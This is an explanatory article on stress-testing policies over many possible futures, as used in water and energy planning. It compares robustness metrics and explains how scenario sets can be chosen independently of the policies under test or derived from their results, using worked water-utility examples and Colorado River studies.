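# Fixed and policy-derived scenarios in stress-testing

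## What does it mean to stress-test a policy?

A stress test of a policy runs it, usually in a computer model, through many possible futures to find out where it holds up and where it fails. The policy can be a plan for new reservoirs, a rule for releasing water from a dam, a carbon tax or a bank's portfolio. Each future is a scenario, a complete set of values for the conditions the planner cannot control, such as rainfall or population. Analysts can fix the scenarios before they look at any policy, or derive them from how the policies under test behave, and the two approaches can give different results for the same policy. The idea came to planning from engineering and finance, where testers load a system until it breaks. Much of the method now comes from water supply and flood protection, where a decision can bind a region for most of a century.

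### The trouble with a single forecast

The older way of planning is to make a best estimate of the future and find the policy that does best in it. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, call this "predict-then-act" and cite the Channel Tunnel as a warning. Most of the tunnel's traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than forecast.

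One reply is that the forecasters should have given odds instead of a single number. Sometimes that is enough. For example, a shopper choosing a supermarket queue doesn't know how long each will take, but can put sensible probabilities on it. This approach fails under deep uncertainty, when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how much the various outcomes matter.

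A single project can have all of these problems. *Beyond the traditional paradigm of water resources management* (Wu, Eamen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of how Adelaide, in Australia, should combine its sources of water. Nobody could confidently predict how climate change would affect rainfall and evaporation. The boundary of the system was also debatable. The study included reservoirs, rivers, desalinated seawater, recycled wastewater and stormwater, but left out groundwater and rainwater from roofs, partly for political reasons. People also disagreed about what would make a good solution. The public objected so strongly to drinking recycled wastewater and stormwater that the project allowed both only for other uses, which changed the set of solutions it could find.

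Testing a policy over many futures avoids part of the disagreement over how likely each future is. Two people who disagree about the likelihood of a severe drought may still agree on what a given plan would do in one. Testing this way also changes the debate over the plan, because when a policy rests on a forecast, its opponents can attack the forecast without addressing the policy, even if the policy is sounder than the forecast.

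A serious objection to working without probabilities comes from the debate over climate scenarios, where some argue that if experts decline to say how likely each future is, everyone else will supply their own, worse estimates. A planner with one budget to spend must eventually give some futures more weight than others. A stress test can postpone that judgement until the planner has seen which futures affect the choice.

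A stress test also cannot include an event that nobody thought to put into the model, however much computing is available. Marchau and colleagues distinguish cases in which people can still describe a wide range of plausible futures from cases in which they know only that they do not know. Stress tests apply to the first kind. Even there, the effort isn't always worthwhile. It is likely to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is complex enough to surprise the people who know it best. When there are few options and the risks are well understood, a conventional forecast does nearly as well with less work.

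In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) catalogued 16 tools and 28 guides and other resources, but found that practical uptake of these methods was still limited. They also found some bias towards water in the material, so most of the worked examples probably involve rivers and reservoirs.

### The parts of a test

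Analysts often divide a test into four parts, labelled XLRM, a scheme from a 2003 book by RAND, an American research organisation. X stands for the uncertain factors outside the planner's control, L for the policy levers the planner can set, R for the relationships that connect these factors and levers to outcomes, and M for the measures of performance. In the Adelaide project, the uncertain factors included rainfall, temperature and evaporation, and the levers were the amounts of water to take from each source. Simulation models supplied the relationships, and the measures were cost, energy use and harm to the environment.

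Planners use a model because people are bad at working out in their heads how complex systems behave. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, point to experiments in which people reasoning about such systems ignored feedback, overlooked delays and expected effects to grow in proportion to their causes. A model can account for feedback, delays and disproportionate effects. Each run shows what would happen if a particular set of assumptions were true, not what will happen. Planners learn very little from a single run, so they compare a great many.

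A little notation helps from here on. Let l stand for a policy and s for a scenario. Then f(l, s) is the result of policy l in scenario s on one measure, say the percentage of years in which a city's supply covers its demand. The scenarios used in the test form the scenario set, S. A test of 5 policies over 1,000 scenarios therefore produces 5,000 values of f for each measure, and nobody can choose a policy by staring at 5,000 numbers. A robustness metric is a rule that boils a policy's results over the whole set down to one number, R(l, S). (This R stands for robustness and has nothing to do with the R in XLRM.)

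### Three ways to score a policy

Many such rules exist, and three of them do most of the work.

The first is the share of scenarios in which the policy meets a threshold. If the city wants supply to cover demand in at least 90% of years, R(l, S) is the number of scenarios with f(l, s) ≥ 90 divided by the number of scenarios in S, and higher values are better. This is the common version of what decision theorists call the domain criterion, which measures how much of the scenario space (all plausible combinations of conditions) a policy meets the threshold in.

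The worst result, R(l, S), is the smallest value of f(l, s) over all s in S. A planner who uses it picks the policy whose worst result is highest, a rule known as maximin.

The regret of policy l in a scenario is the best result that any candidate achieves there minus the result of l. R(l, S) is the largest regret of l over the scenarios in S. Lower regret is better, and a regret of zero means that no other candidate would have done better.

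Suppose a city must choose between a larger reservoir and a desalination plant, and tests both in three scenarios. All the figures are invented, and the scenario columns give the percentage of years in which supply covers demand.

| Policy | Wet | Dry | Very dry | Share of scenarios at 90 or above | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 98 | 94 | 70 | 2 of 3 | 70 | 6 |
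| Desalination plant | 84 | 82 | 76 | 0 of 3 | 76 | 14 |

The reservoir does better on the threshold and on regret. It falls 6 points short of the desalination plant in the very dry future, while the plant falls 14 points short of the reservoir in the wet one. The plant does better on the worst result, scoring 76 to the reservoir's 70. The policies, scenarios and model are the same in every column.

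The threshold is also a choice, and if it is lowered from 90 to 75, the desalination plant passes in all three scenarios while the reservoir still passes in two. The plant then ranks higher by the threshold but lower by regret, so any two of these metrics can rank the options differently on the same six numbers.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain such disagreements by dividing the calculation of each metric into three steps. The first step leaves the raw results as they are, converts them into regrets, or converts them into passes and fails. The second selects which scenarios to use. The threshold share uses every scenario in S, while the worst result and the largest regret each use only one. The third combines the selected values, for instance by averaging them. Two metrics that differ in these steps can rank policies differently, but only if the policies'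 ranking changes from one scenario to another. If the reservoir had done better than the plant in all three futures, none of the three metrics could have ranked it below the plant.

Regret also depends on the candidate pool, the full list of policies being compared. Adding a third policy that scores 80 in the wet future, 80 in the dry one and 95 in the very dry one raises the reservoir's largest regret from 6 to 25, but the desalination plant's only from 14 to 19. The plant now ranks above the reservoir on regret, although neither policy's scores have changed. The addition doesn't change either policy's worst result or threshold share.

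The choice of metric depends on what the planner most wants to avoid. For a city's water supply, where the priority is to keep the taps running, McPhail and colleagues suggest a threshold. If the worry is spending money on facilities that turn out to be unnecessary, they suggest regret, applied to cost. The more severe the consequences of failure, the stronger the case for a metric based on extreme scenarios. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five metrics on policies for making the European energy system more sustainable, recommends using several at once, since each captures a different aspect of robustness. That is sensible, but when the metrics disagree, as they do in the table, someone still has to decide whether 6 points in a severe drought matter more than 14 in a wet decade.

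### From testing to revising

Robust Decision Making (RDM) builds these tests into a procedure for improving policies. It grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British force set sail on its two-month voyage, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight. R. J. Lempert, who tells the story in the volume by Marchau and colleagues, thinks the sceptics should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them.

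RDM starts from a decision. The participants agree on their goals, options, uncertainties and a model, and they propose one or more policies, often a plan that an agency already has. Analysts run each policy through many scenarios and store every result. They then search the results for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes, a step called scenario discovery. For the reservoir above, they might find that it fails when rainfall drops by a fifth and demand grows at the same time. A policy's failure region is the part of the scenario space where it misses its threshold.

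Analysts can then plot how the candidates compare as the failure conditions become more likely, so that someone who prefers the reservoir can see how unlikely a severe drought would have to be to justify that preference. This partly answers the objection about missing odds, because participants no longer need a probability for every future. They only need to judge whether the probability of one particular danger is above or below a certain level.

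The last step is to revise the policy and test it again. Revisions are often adaptive. For example, planners might build the reservoir now, monitor rainfall, and start on a desalination plant if rainfall reaches a chosen warning level. The revised plan may have its own failure region, so analysts repeat the procedure. In the usual form of RDM that Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe, analysts use a threshold to find failures and regret to compare the leading candidates.

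An early application compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, the two together, and neither. The analysts calculated each option's regret in each scenario and looked for the option whose regret stayed low across the widest range of scenarios, which amounts to setting a threshold on regret. Combining the tax and subsidies was robust by both this rule and the largest-regret rule, so the metrics sometimes agree.

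### Which scenarios go into the set?

Everything so far has taken S as given. Without the very dry future in the table, the reservoir meets the 90% threshold in every scenario, has a better worst result than the desalination plant (94 against 82) and has no regret. The case for the desalination plant depended on that one scenario, so whoever chooses whether to include it largely determines the outcome of the test.

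No test can include every possible scenario, so someone has to choose which to include. Ten uncertain factors with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, and most real factors vary continuously. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) found that water planning studies tend to use three to nine scenarios when these are coherent stories about the future, usually written with stakeholders' help. Studies use from about 100 to about 15,000 when a computer generates the scenarios to cover a broad range of combined changes.

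Using many scenarios does not make their selection neutral. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that even an analysis that assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios makes assumptions about how far each uncertain factor can range and whether the factors vary independently. An analyst who lets rainfall fall by at most 10% will not find out how the reservoir performs when it falls by 20%. The very dry future might be in S because a panel of residents asked for it, because an even sample included it, or because an algorithm searched for conditions in which the reservoir fails. Its row of numbers would look the same in each case, so a reader of the final score also needs to know which scenarios went into S and who or what picked them.

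## When does a scenario set depend on the policy?

Scenario selection is policy-dependent if swapping a policy on the shortlist would change which scenarios the analyst tests on, and policy-independent if the same scenarios would serve for any shortlist. Suppose the city choosing between a reservoir and a desalination plant replaces the plant with a pipeline on its shortlist. If the analyst would then test on different scenarios, the original set depended on the policies.

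A procedure for choosing scenarios is policy-independent only if swapping one policy for another would never change the set it selects. Everything else has to stay the same during the swap, including the model, the goals and, if a computer draws the sample, the random seed, because without a fixed seed the sample changes on every draw whatever the policies are. One swap that leaves the set unchanged is weak evidence of independence, since two policies may fail in the same places.

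Policies can fail in different scenarios even when the scenario set doesn't depend on the policy. If an analyst fixes 1,000 scenarios in advance, the reservoir and the plant will fail in different ones, but both still face the same 1,000. Scenario discovery usually starts from a policy-independent set like this and ends with a policy-dependent description of where one policy fails. The scenarios themselves become policy-dependent only when someone uses that description to pick them for another test.

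### Four cases in one example

In this invented example, a water utility does not know how severe drought will become (d) or how fast demand will grow (g). Both variables run from 0 to 1, so each scenario is a point (d, g) in a square, which is the scenario space. The utility is considering three policies. Policy A, a reservoir, fails when d exceeds 0.8. Policy B, a conservation programme, fails when g exceeds 0.7. Policy C, a desalination plant, always supplies enough water but misses its cost target when g is below 0.25, because the expensive plant then stands partly idle.

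The scenario set depends on which results the selector uses, where the selector is the analyst, panel or algorithm that picks the scenarios.

| Type of selection | Results the selector uses | Scenario set for the utility | Effect of replacing B with another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | An even grid over the square | None |
| Baseline | Those of one existing plan, here A | d above 0.8 | None |
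| Pool | Those of all the candidates | Every scenario in which A, B or C fails | The shared set usually changes |
| Policy-specific | Each policy's own | For A, d above 0.8; for B, g above 0.7; for C, g below 0.25 | Only the set for the replaced policy changes |

**Blind selection** is the only policy-independent case. The grid might have 100 points, with d and g each taking the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. But a blind set need not be evenly spaced or a good test. If the utility used only droughts from its own records, and none of those had exceeded 0.6, the set would still be policy-independent, but policy A would pass every scenario.

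**Baseline selection** suits an agency that already has a plan. The utility runs A over a trial sample, keeps the scenarios in which A fails, and tests all three policies on those. This set still covers every value of demand growth, so B and C can fail too, though only during severe drought. The choice of baseline can completely hide another policy's weakness: if B were the baseline, the set would contain only scenarios with g above 0.7, and C could not fail in any of them.

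*Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023) includes a hypothetical Colorado River case that shows the same effect with a single uncertain factor. The current operating rules fail when flow into the reservoirs drops below 95% of its historical average, and the same rules with added desalination plants fail below 90%. A scenario at 93%, chosen because the current rules fail there, makes desalination look safe, although both options fail at 88%.

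The baseline may also be an old plan that nobody intends to keep. The selection then counts as policy-independent, because the old plan is not under test and swapping one candidate for another does not change the scenario set. The set is still weighted towards scenarios that expose the old plan's weaknesses, and readers should know that.

**Pool selection** uses the results of every candidate to make one shared set. Keeping every scenario in which at least one policy fails leaves out only the middle of the square, where d is at most 0.8 and g lies between 0.25 and 0.7. A selector with less computing time could keep one scenario for each pattern of failure. B and C never fail together, so there are five patterns:

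- A alone, for example at (0.9, 0.5)
- B alone, at (0.4, 0.85)
- C alone, at (0.4, 0.1)
- A and B, at (0.9, 0.85)
- A and C, at (0.9, 0.1)

If the utility drops C from the shortlist, nothing fails at (0.4, 0.1) any more, and (0.9, 0.1) duplicates the first pattern. The set shrinks from five scenarios to three, so A and B face a different test although neither has changed.

**Policy-specific selection** gives each policy its own scenarios. The score R(l, S) becomes R(l, S_l), so both the policy and the scenario set change from one row of the results to the next. The scores can't be used to compare the utility's policies, because each policy's set contains only scenarios in which that policy fails. The sets for B and C share no scenarios. The sets can still guide improvements to each policy. The reservoir's engineers should work on drought, and the conservation team on rapid growth.

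Policies can be compared fairly if the selector measures how far conditions must move before each one fails. Info-gap decision theory does roughly this. Kwakkel and Haasnoot describe it as sampling outward from a reference scenario, a single best estimate of the future, until the policy stops meeting its target. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) and measuring along the axes, A survives a change of 0.3, B of 0.2 and C of 0.25. The starting point and directions are the same for every policy, and only the stopping point depends on results, so the method falls between blind and policy-specific selection. The ranking also depends on the starting point. From (0.5, 0.4), B survives a change of 0.3 and C only 0.15, which moves B from last place to a tie for first.

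### Where dependence enters

An analyst builds a scenario set in several steps, and a policy's results can influence any of them. Even if the analyst samples evenly across the factors, somebody may have chosen those factors after looking at one policy.

The policy can first affect the scenario set through that list. Models often have dozens of uncertain inputs, and analysts use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the results, to decide which ones to vary. Bonham recommends this scoping because it saves computing time and makes the study easier to discuss. But an input's importance depends on the policy in the model. If the utility's analyst screens the factors using policy A, demand growth has no effect, so the analyst drops it from the list. The analyst then fixes g at 0.5 and finds that B and C never fail, however evenly d is sampled.

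The parameter ranges can also depend on the policy. Suppose the utility tests A with d between 0 and 0.7, finds no failures, and extends the range to 1 to find out what would make A fail. If B had been the only candidate, the utility would have found failures from rapid demand growth immediately and might not have extended the drought range. Basing the range on what is physically possible avoids this dependence, as long as nobody adjusts it after seeing the results.

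Adaptive sampling uses early model runs to find where results change sharply, then places later runs there. For policy A, the new points would gather along the line d = 0.8, and for policy B along g = 0.7. Bonham lists adaptive sampling as a research opportunity for this field.

Analysts also pick small scenario sets from larger ones. Bonham reports a Colorado River study that chose 500 futures from nearly two million, using an algorithm that tries to cover the range of conditions. That selection was blind, but it would have been baseline selection if the study had kept the 500 futures with the worst shortages under the current rules.

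Weights are the last step, and they can change a test after all the model runs are finished. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, give each scenario s the weight

c(s) = p(s) / h(s)

where h(s) is the probability density the analysts used when sampling and p(s) is the density that somebody believes is right. Adding up the weights of the scenarios in which a policy fails, and dividing by the total number of scenarios, estimates its chance of failure under that belief. Suppose the utility samples its square evenly, so that a fifth of the scenarios have d above 0.8, and an expert thinks the true chance of such a drought is one in ten. Those scenarios get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the rest get 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The utility doesn't have to run the model again.

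No policy's result appears in c(s), so these weights are policy-independent, even though the method applies them after scenario discovery has located the failures. Weighting each scenario by the size of the shortage it causes would make the weights policy-dependent. A weight of zero removes a scenario, so weighting can have the same effect as selection.

Dependence can also enter before anyone runs a model. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, warn that planners tend to design scenarios they already know and feel confident of handling, and suggest that an independent party should write them. The planners have not used any model results, but they have a good idea of what the results would be. With a different plan, they would have felt confident about different futures and designed different scenarios. This kind of dependence is the hardest to detect because the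 files contain no record of it.

A scenario set can be designed for a particular decision without depending on the policy being tested. Wheatcroft and colleagues contrast public scenarios, such as those that Britain's National Grid publishes for energy planning, with the ones an insurer might have to write for itself about driverless cars. General scenarios cost less because many people can reuse them, but they fit any one question less well. A set written for the utility's choice of water supply can still be blind to the policy if it would stay the same whichever supplies were on the shortlist.

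### What the literature calls the distinction

"Policy-independent" and "policy-dependent" are not standard terms. Several other pairs come close, and each divides the methods in a slightly different place.

Kwakkel and Haasnoot distinguish exploration, which samples the scenario space systematically to answer questions such as when a policy would do well, from search, which uses optimisation to find particular points, such as the worst thing that could happen. They add a third option, in which the analyst specifies the scenarios beforehand. Search over scenarios is usually policy-dependent, because finding the worst scenario requires a policy's results, while exploration and pre-specified scenarios are usually not. However, an algorithm can also search for the most evenly spread set of points without running any policy. Analysts also use "exploration" and "search" to describe how they find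 policies, so a study that "uses search" may have searched only for better policies, such as reservoir rules, and sampled its scenarios without using any policy's results.

McPhail and colleagues use an older classification of scenarios as predictive (what is likely to happen), explorative (what could happen) or normative (how a specific future could come about). They classify the products of scenario discovery as normative, along with the conditions that make one option preferable to another and the tipping points at which a policy stops performing adequately. All of these require policy results, so their "normative" is close to policy-dependent. The general definition is wider, since a planner could describe how a region might reach a chosen population by 2050 without testing any water policy.

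Their study also includes "targeted" sets, which rank each input from worst to best and pair them in that order, so that the lowest supply goes with the highest demand. The selector doesn't need to run a policy to build such a set, but does need to know which direction is bad for each input. This is safe enough for the utility's reservoir and conservation programme, because severe drought and fast growth are either bad or harmless for both. But Policy C fails when demand grows slowly. A set that pairs severe drought with fast growth would place C's failures among its supposedly best scenarios and leave out severe drought with slow growth, where A and C both fail. Targeted selection is policy-independent only if the selector would rank the inputs the same way for any shortlist of policies.

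*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) describes the pair of approaches closest to this distinction. The vulnerability approach selects scenarios that show where proposed policies are weak, so the set depends on the policies. The diversity approach selects scenarios that span a wide range of futures. That set is independent of the policies if the selector measures diversity in conditions, such as d and g, but not if the selector measures it in outcomes, since outcomes come from running policies.

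*Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2024) compares methods by ease of interpretation, flexibility and accuracy. The chapter of the same name in Bonham's thesis also sorts them by the form of their results, which may be pass or fail, several classes, or a continuous scale. Neither classifies methods by whether the scenario set depends on the policy.

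The chapter's vocabulary keeps this distinction. Bonham calls the combinations of conditions that go into the model "states of the world", and says they can come from existing projections, a subsample of those projections, or a new sample. As he describes them, all three routes are blind to the policy. He reserves "scenario" for the short description of failure conditions produced after the runs. A "scenario" may therefore be an input fixed before testing in one study and a finding about a particular policy in another, so anyone comparing the two has to check which meaning applies.

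### Scenario neutrality

Scenario neutrality is an assumption about sampling and is distinct from policy-independence. Ciullo and colleagues define it as the assumption that how analysts generate scenarios does not affect a policy's robustness, as long as the scenarios are uniformly distributed and span a wide enough range. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), from the Society for Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU), describes the practice behind this assumption. Analysts first treat all states of the world as equally likely, and later judge their relevance and likelihood with stakeholders.

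Ciullo and colleagues claim that five leading planning frameworks, including info-gap decision theory and decision scaling, rely on scenario neutrality. That looks too broad, because info-gap samples outward from a best estimate, which is hardly an even sample of everything plausible, and according to Kwakkel and Haasnoot, decision scaling sometimes uses climate information to limit its sample.

A scenario set can be policy-independent without being neutral. Policy-independence depends on how someone chose the scenarios, while neutrality means that the choice doesn't affect the scores. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares Colorado River scenarios based on recent history, climate projections and reconstructions of the ancient climate. None of these sources depends on the policy a water manager proposes, but they can still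 produce different robustness scores. Conversely, an even sample can be policy-dependent, as when the utility uses policy A to screen out demand growth and then samples drought uniformly.

### When the policy changes the future

Under decision-dependent uncertainty, adopting a policy changes how likely a future is. A new reservoir might encourage developers to build more houses, making rapid demand growth more likely, while a conservation programme might make it less likely. In policy-dependent selection, the policy's results affect only which scenarios the analyst chooses. Picking scenarios with d above 0.8 because the reservoir fails there does not make a drought any more likely.

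Either the scenarios or their probabilities can depend on the policy without the other doing so. For example, the utility could use the same blind grid for every policy but give the scenarios with g above 0.7 a combined probability of 0.4 under the reservoir and 0.1 under conservation. Swapping the policies would change these probabilities, so the swap test must also check whether they changed because of how the policies performed or because of how the policies would affect demand. Only a change caused by performance is policy-dependent selection.

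How much a policy can change the future depends on who adopts it. Wheatcroft and colleagues give the example of a British city considering a district heating scheme, which pipes heat to many buildings from a shared source. The city cannot control the wholesale price of electricity and can only limit the damage if it rises, but it might directly control subsidies for solar panels. The world's governments acting together largely control greenhouse gas emissions, while a single business has hardly any control over them. A quantity such as emissions can therefore be a policy lever in one test and an outside condition in another.

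When analysts understand the effect well, they can often handle it by redefining the uncertain factor. The utility could define g as demand growth excluding any policy's effects, and have the model add the demand from houses built because of the reservoir or subtract the water that conservation saves. It can then test all three policies against the same values of g. If nobody knows how strongly developers would respond to a reservoir, the strength of that response becomes a third uncertain factor, so the scenarios span a cube instead of a square.

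## How are scenarios fixed before the policies are tested?

Planners who fix their scenarios in advance usually write a few stories about the future, have a computer spread a large sample over the scenario space, or pick a few scenarios that lie far apart. None of these methods requires results from the policies being tested.

### Stories built from drivers of change

To build a narrative set, planners list the drivers of change that matter to the decision, such as population or technology, and give each driver a few possible states. They choose combinations of states that make sense together, write a story around each combination, and turn the stories into numbers for a model. The details vary a good deal, and PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, concludes in *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) that there is no single, clearly defined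 method.

The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published a well-known set of scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000). The number of possible futures is infinite, so the IPCC team organised its scenarios around four narrative storylines, partly to keep the set manageable. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The report treats all 40 as equally valid and gives none of them a probability.

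Deciding which combinations of driver states make sense is the hard part, because their number grows exponentially with the number of drivers. One way to do it openly is cross-impact balance, which Ross (2026) describes and extends in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Experts fill in a table scoring how strongly each state of one driver favours each state of another. For any combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each state receives from the other drivers. The combination is consistent if no driver has an alternative state with a higher total.

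Suppose the water utility's planners use three drivers with two states each: rainfall (normal or low), migration into the city (low or high) and demand growth (slow or fast). They give these scores:

- Normal rainfall adds 1 point to high migration and 1 to slow demand growth, because gardens need less watering.
- Low rainfall adds 1 point to low migration and 1 to fast demand growth.
- High migration adds 2 points to fast demand growth, and low migration adds 2 to slow demand growth.

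Nothing affects rainfall, so either state is acceptable. Only two of the eight combinations remain. One has normal rainfall, high migration and fast growth. The other has low rainfall, low migration and slow growth, because slow growth gets 2 points from migration while fast growth gets only 1 from rainfall.

The planners have just excluded low rainfall with fast growth, the combination that would cause problems for both the reservoir and the conservation programme. No policy's results influenced them, and each score looks sensible by itself. If they had decided that low rainfall has no effect on migration, they would also have kept low rainfall with high migration and fast growth. Ross cites critics who object that such checks can admit very few scenarios, or none, and cannot guarantee a cautious estimate of risk. In one of his extensions, which treats the scores as uncertain, the analyst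 generates many versions of the table and looks for futures that are rare under the central version but plausible under others.

### Large samples that cover the space

A computer can generate scenarios that fall between the narrative ones, usually by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw n scenarios, the analyst divides the range of each factor into n equal slices and samples so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one scenario.

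With the utility's two factors, drought severity (d) and demand growth (g), and five scenarios, each slice is 0.2 wide. The computer draws one random value from each slice of d and one from each slice of g, then shuffles the g values and pairs them with the d values. One possible result is:

| Scenario | d | g | Policy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.46 | None |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.88 | B, conservation programme |
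| 3 | 0.52 | 0.12 | C, desalination plant |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | None |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 | A, reservoir |

The last column, which does not affect the draw, comes from the failure rules in the earlier example, where A fails when d exceeds 0.8, B when g exceeds 0.7, and C when g is below 0.25.

A fails in exactly one of the five scenarios, however the computer shuffles the values, because its failure region is the top slice of d. Five purely random scenarios would all miss that slice 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Latin hypercube sampling helps much less with combinations of factors. About 30% of five-scenario Latin hypercubes include a case in which A and B both fail, compared with 27% of purely random sets of five.

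An unlucky shuffle can also pair the values of d and g in order, from the lowest of each to the highest. All five scenarios then lie along a diagonal and leave two corners of the square empty, although every slice still contains one scenario. Analysts can guard against this by drawing several hypercubes and keeping the one whose scenarios are furthest apart.

The advantage is that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the number of factors. A grid with only two values for each of 30 factors would need more than a billion runs. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (Burton, Nijsse and Salter, 2025) covered 30 inputs with 500 runs. Its model simulates how investors in 71 regions choose among 22 technologies for generating and storing electricity. Fifteen of the inputs were outside conditions, such as coal prices and the time it takes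 to build a solar farm, and the other fifteen set the strength of various policies.

Even 500 runs provide little information about any one policy when the policies vary too. So the researchers used the runs to train emulators, statistical approximations that predict the model's results almost instantly. They then drew 20,000 samples of the outside conditions for each policy they examined. For India in 2030, they set targets for renewable energy share, emissions and electricity cost, and counted how often each policy package met them.

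When developers could build plants and connect them to the grid quickly, packages that restricted new fossil-fuel plants met the emissions and renewables targets under a much wider range of conditions than a package with only subsidies and a carbon price. When building was slow, all the packages rarely met either target. Adding a carbon price pushed the cost of electricity above its target in every sample. Each package was tested under conditions drawn from the same ranges, so these differences come from the packages rather than from easier or harder tests.

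### A few scenarios chosen to be far apart

If a small set of scenarios has to represent the whole space, because people can't discuss 20,000 futures in a meeting, its scenarios should at least differ from one another. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, identify two common faults in small sets: every scenario stays close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Their remedy, Scenario Diversity Analysis, starts from a list of factors and their possible states, and searches for the set whose scenarios differ most by a mathematical measure.

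They applied it to the storylines behind the climate panel's emissions scenarios and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. Another set could have covered a wider range of possibilities, but this doesn't show that the panel left out anything important. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, later assessed six major global sets and found them fairly diverse. They also point to a trade-off, since adding scenarios can widen the range but may also repeat what the set already contains.

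The set of scenarios depends on how "as different as possible" is defined. Suppose the utility wants scenarios as far apart as possible in its square. With four, it would choose the corners. If it chose a fifth by maximising the smallest distance between any two scenarios, it would add the centre of the square, 0.71 from each corner. If it instead maximised the total of all the distances, it would repeat a corner and so add no new future to the set. The total is 10.24 with the repeated corner and 9.66 with the centre.

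The corners happen to expose failures in all three of the utility's policies, but a policy that failed only under moderate demand growth would pass at every corner. Corners also combine extremes, and some of those combinations may be implausible. Several methods therefore look for scenarios that are both plausible and diverse. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) starts by filtering the possible combinations and ends with a small, diverse set of plausible ones. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) have the same two goals.

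In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) add a third goal, that the set should be comprehensive, and use optimisation to look for scenarios that do well on all three. They tried this on Schelling's segregation model, in which households of two groups move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, so the model's outcomes are hard to guess even though its rules are simple. The search produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios than three older methods, including clustering and a matrix of scenarios built from a few key drivers. But the method was designed around those three criteria, so a harder test would be whether its scenarios expose more weaknesses in actual policies.

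### Thinning a large set

An analyst may want to shrink a large set of scenarios, because each new policy must be tested in every one. One robustness study of the Colorado River took two months of continuous computing. *Subsampling and Space-filling Metrics to Test Ensemble Size for Robustness Analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a robustness analysis loses when it uses fewer scenarios. It used results for 463 policies for reducing water deliveries from Lake Mead, one of the river's two main reservoirs, all tested in the same 500 scenarios of river flow, demand and starting reservoir levels.

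The researchers used a variant of Latin hypercube sampling that picks from existing scenarios. To choose 50 of the 500, the algorithm divides the recorded values of each factor into 50 slices with equal numbers of scenarios. It starts with a random 50 and swaps scenarios to get as close as possible to one per slice for each factor. It uses only the conditions in each scenario, such as average flow in the driest 20 years, and no policy results. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, the researchers drew 30 subsets at each size from 50 to 450, in steps of 50.

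For each of these 270 subsets they ranked the policies again and compared the result with the ranking from all 500 scenarios. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of policies in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

They used a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, and counted a ranking as accurate if tau was at least 0.975. With 463 policies there are 106,953 pairs, so, ignoring ties, about 1,340 pairs can change order before a ranking fails this standard. In the rankings they inspected at that level, though, the same ten policies were still the most robust, and none of them had moved by more than three places.

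Bonham, whose thesis includes the study, reports how many scenarios gave accurate rankings. A policy's regret here means the regret it does not exceed in 90% of scenarios, not its largest regret.

| Measure of performance | Threshold share | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months with Lake Mead critically low | 250 | 400 |
| Longest run of years with shortages | 300 | 400 |
| Largest shortage in one year | 50 | More than 450 |

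The figure of 50 is less impressive than it looks because many of the policies never cut deliveries by more than the target allows, so they pass in every scenario and tie for first place whichever scenarios the analyst keeps. When policies were ranked by regret over the largest shortage, only about a quarter of the subsets gave an accurate ranking, even with 450 of the 500 scenarios kept. In the other cases, thinning saved between a fifth and a half of the runs.

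"Accurate" here means only that a subset agrees with the original 500 scenarios, which are themselves a sample. The researchers needed results from all 500 to learn that 300 would have been enough, so using a subset reduces the number of runs only when more policies are tested later. They therefore looked for a check that requires no runs. They linked the scenarios in each subset into a network with the shortest possible total length and calculated the average link length, which is shorter when the subset fills the space more densely. This average explained between 77% and 91% of the variation in ranking accuracy for five of the six metrics, but only 27% for regret over the largest shortage. If the relationship holds elsewhere, an analyst could choose the size of a set without seeing any policy's results. So far, the evidence comes from only one river and one set of 500 scenarios.

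An accurate ranking also doesn't mean the subset has kept the rare failures. Bonham leaves for future research how many scenarios an analyst needs to find the conditions in which a policy fails.

### One test for every policy

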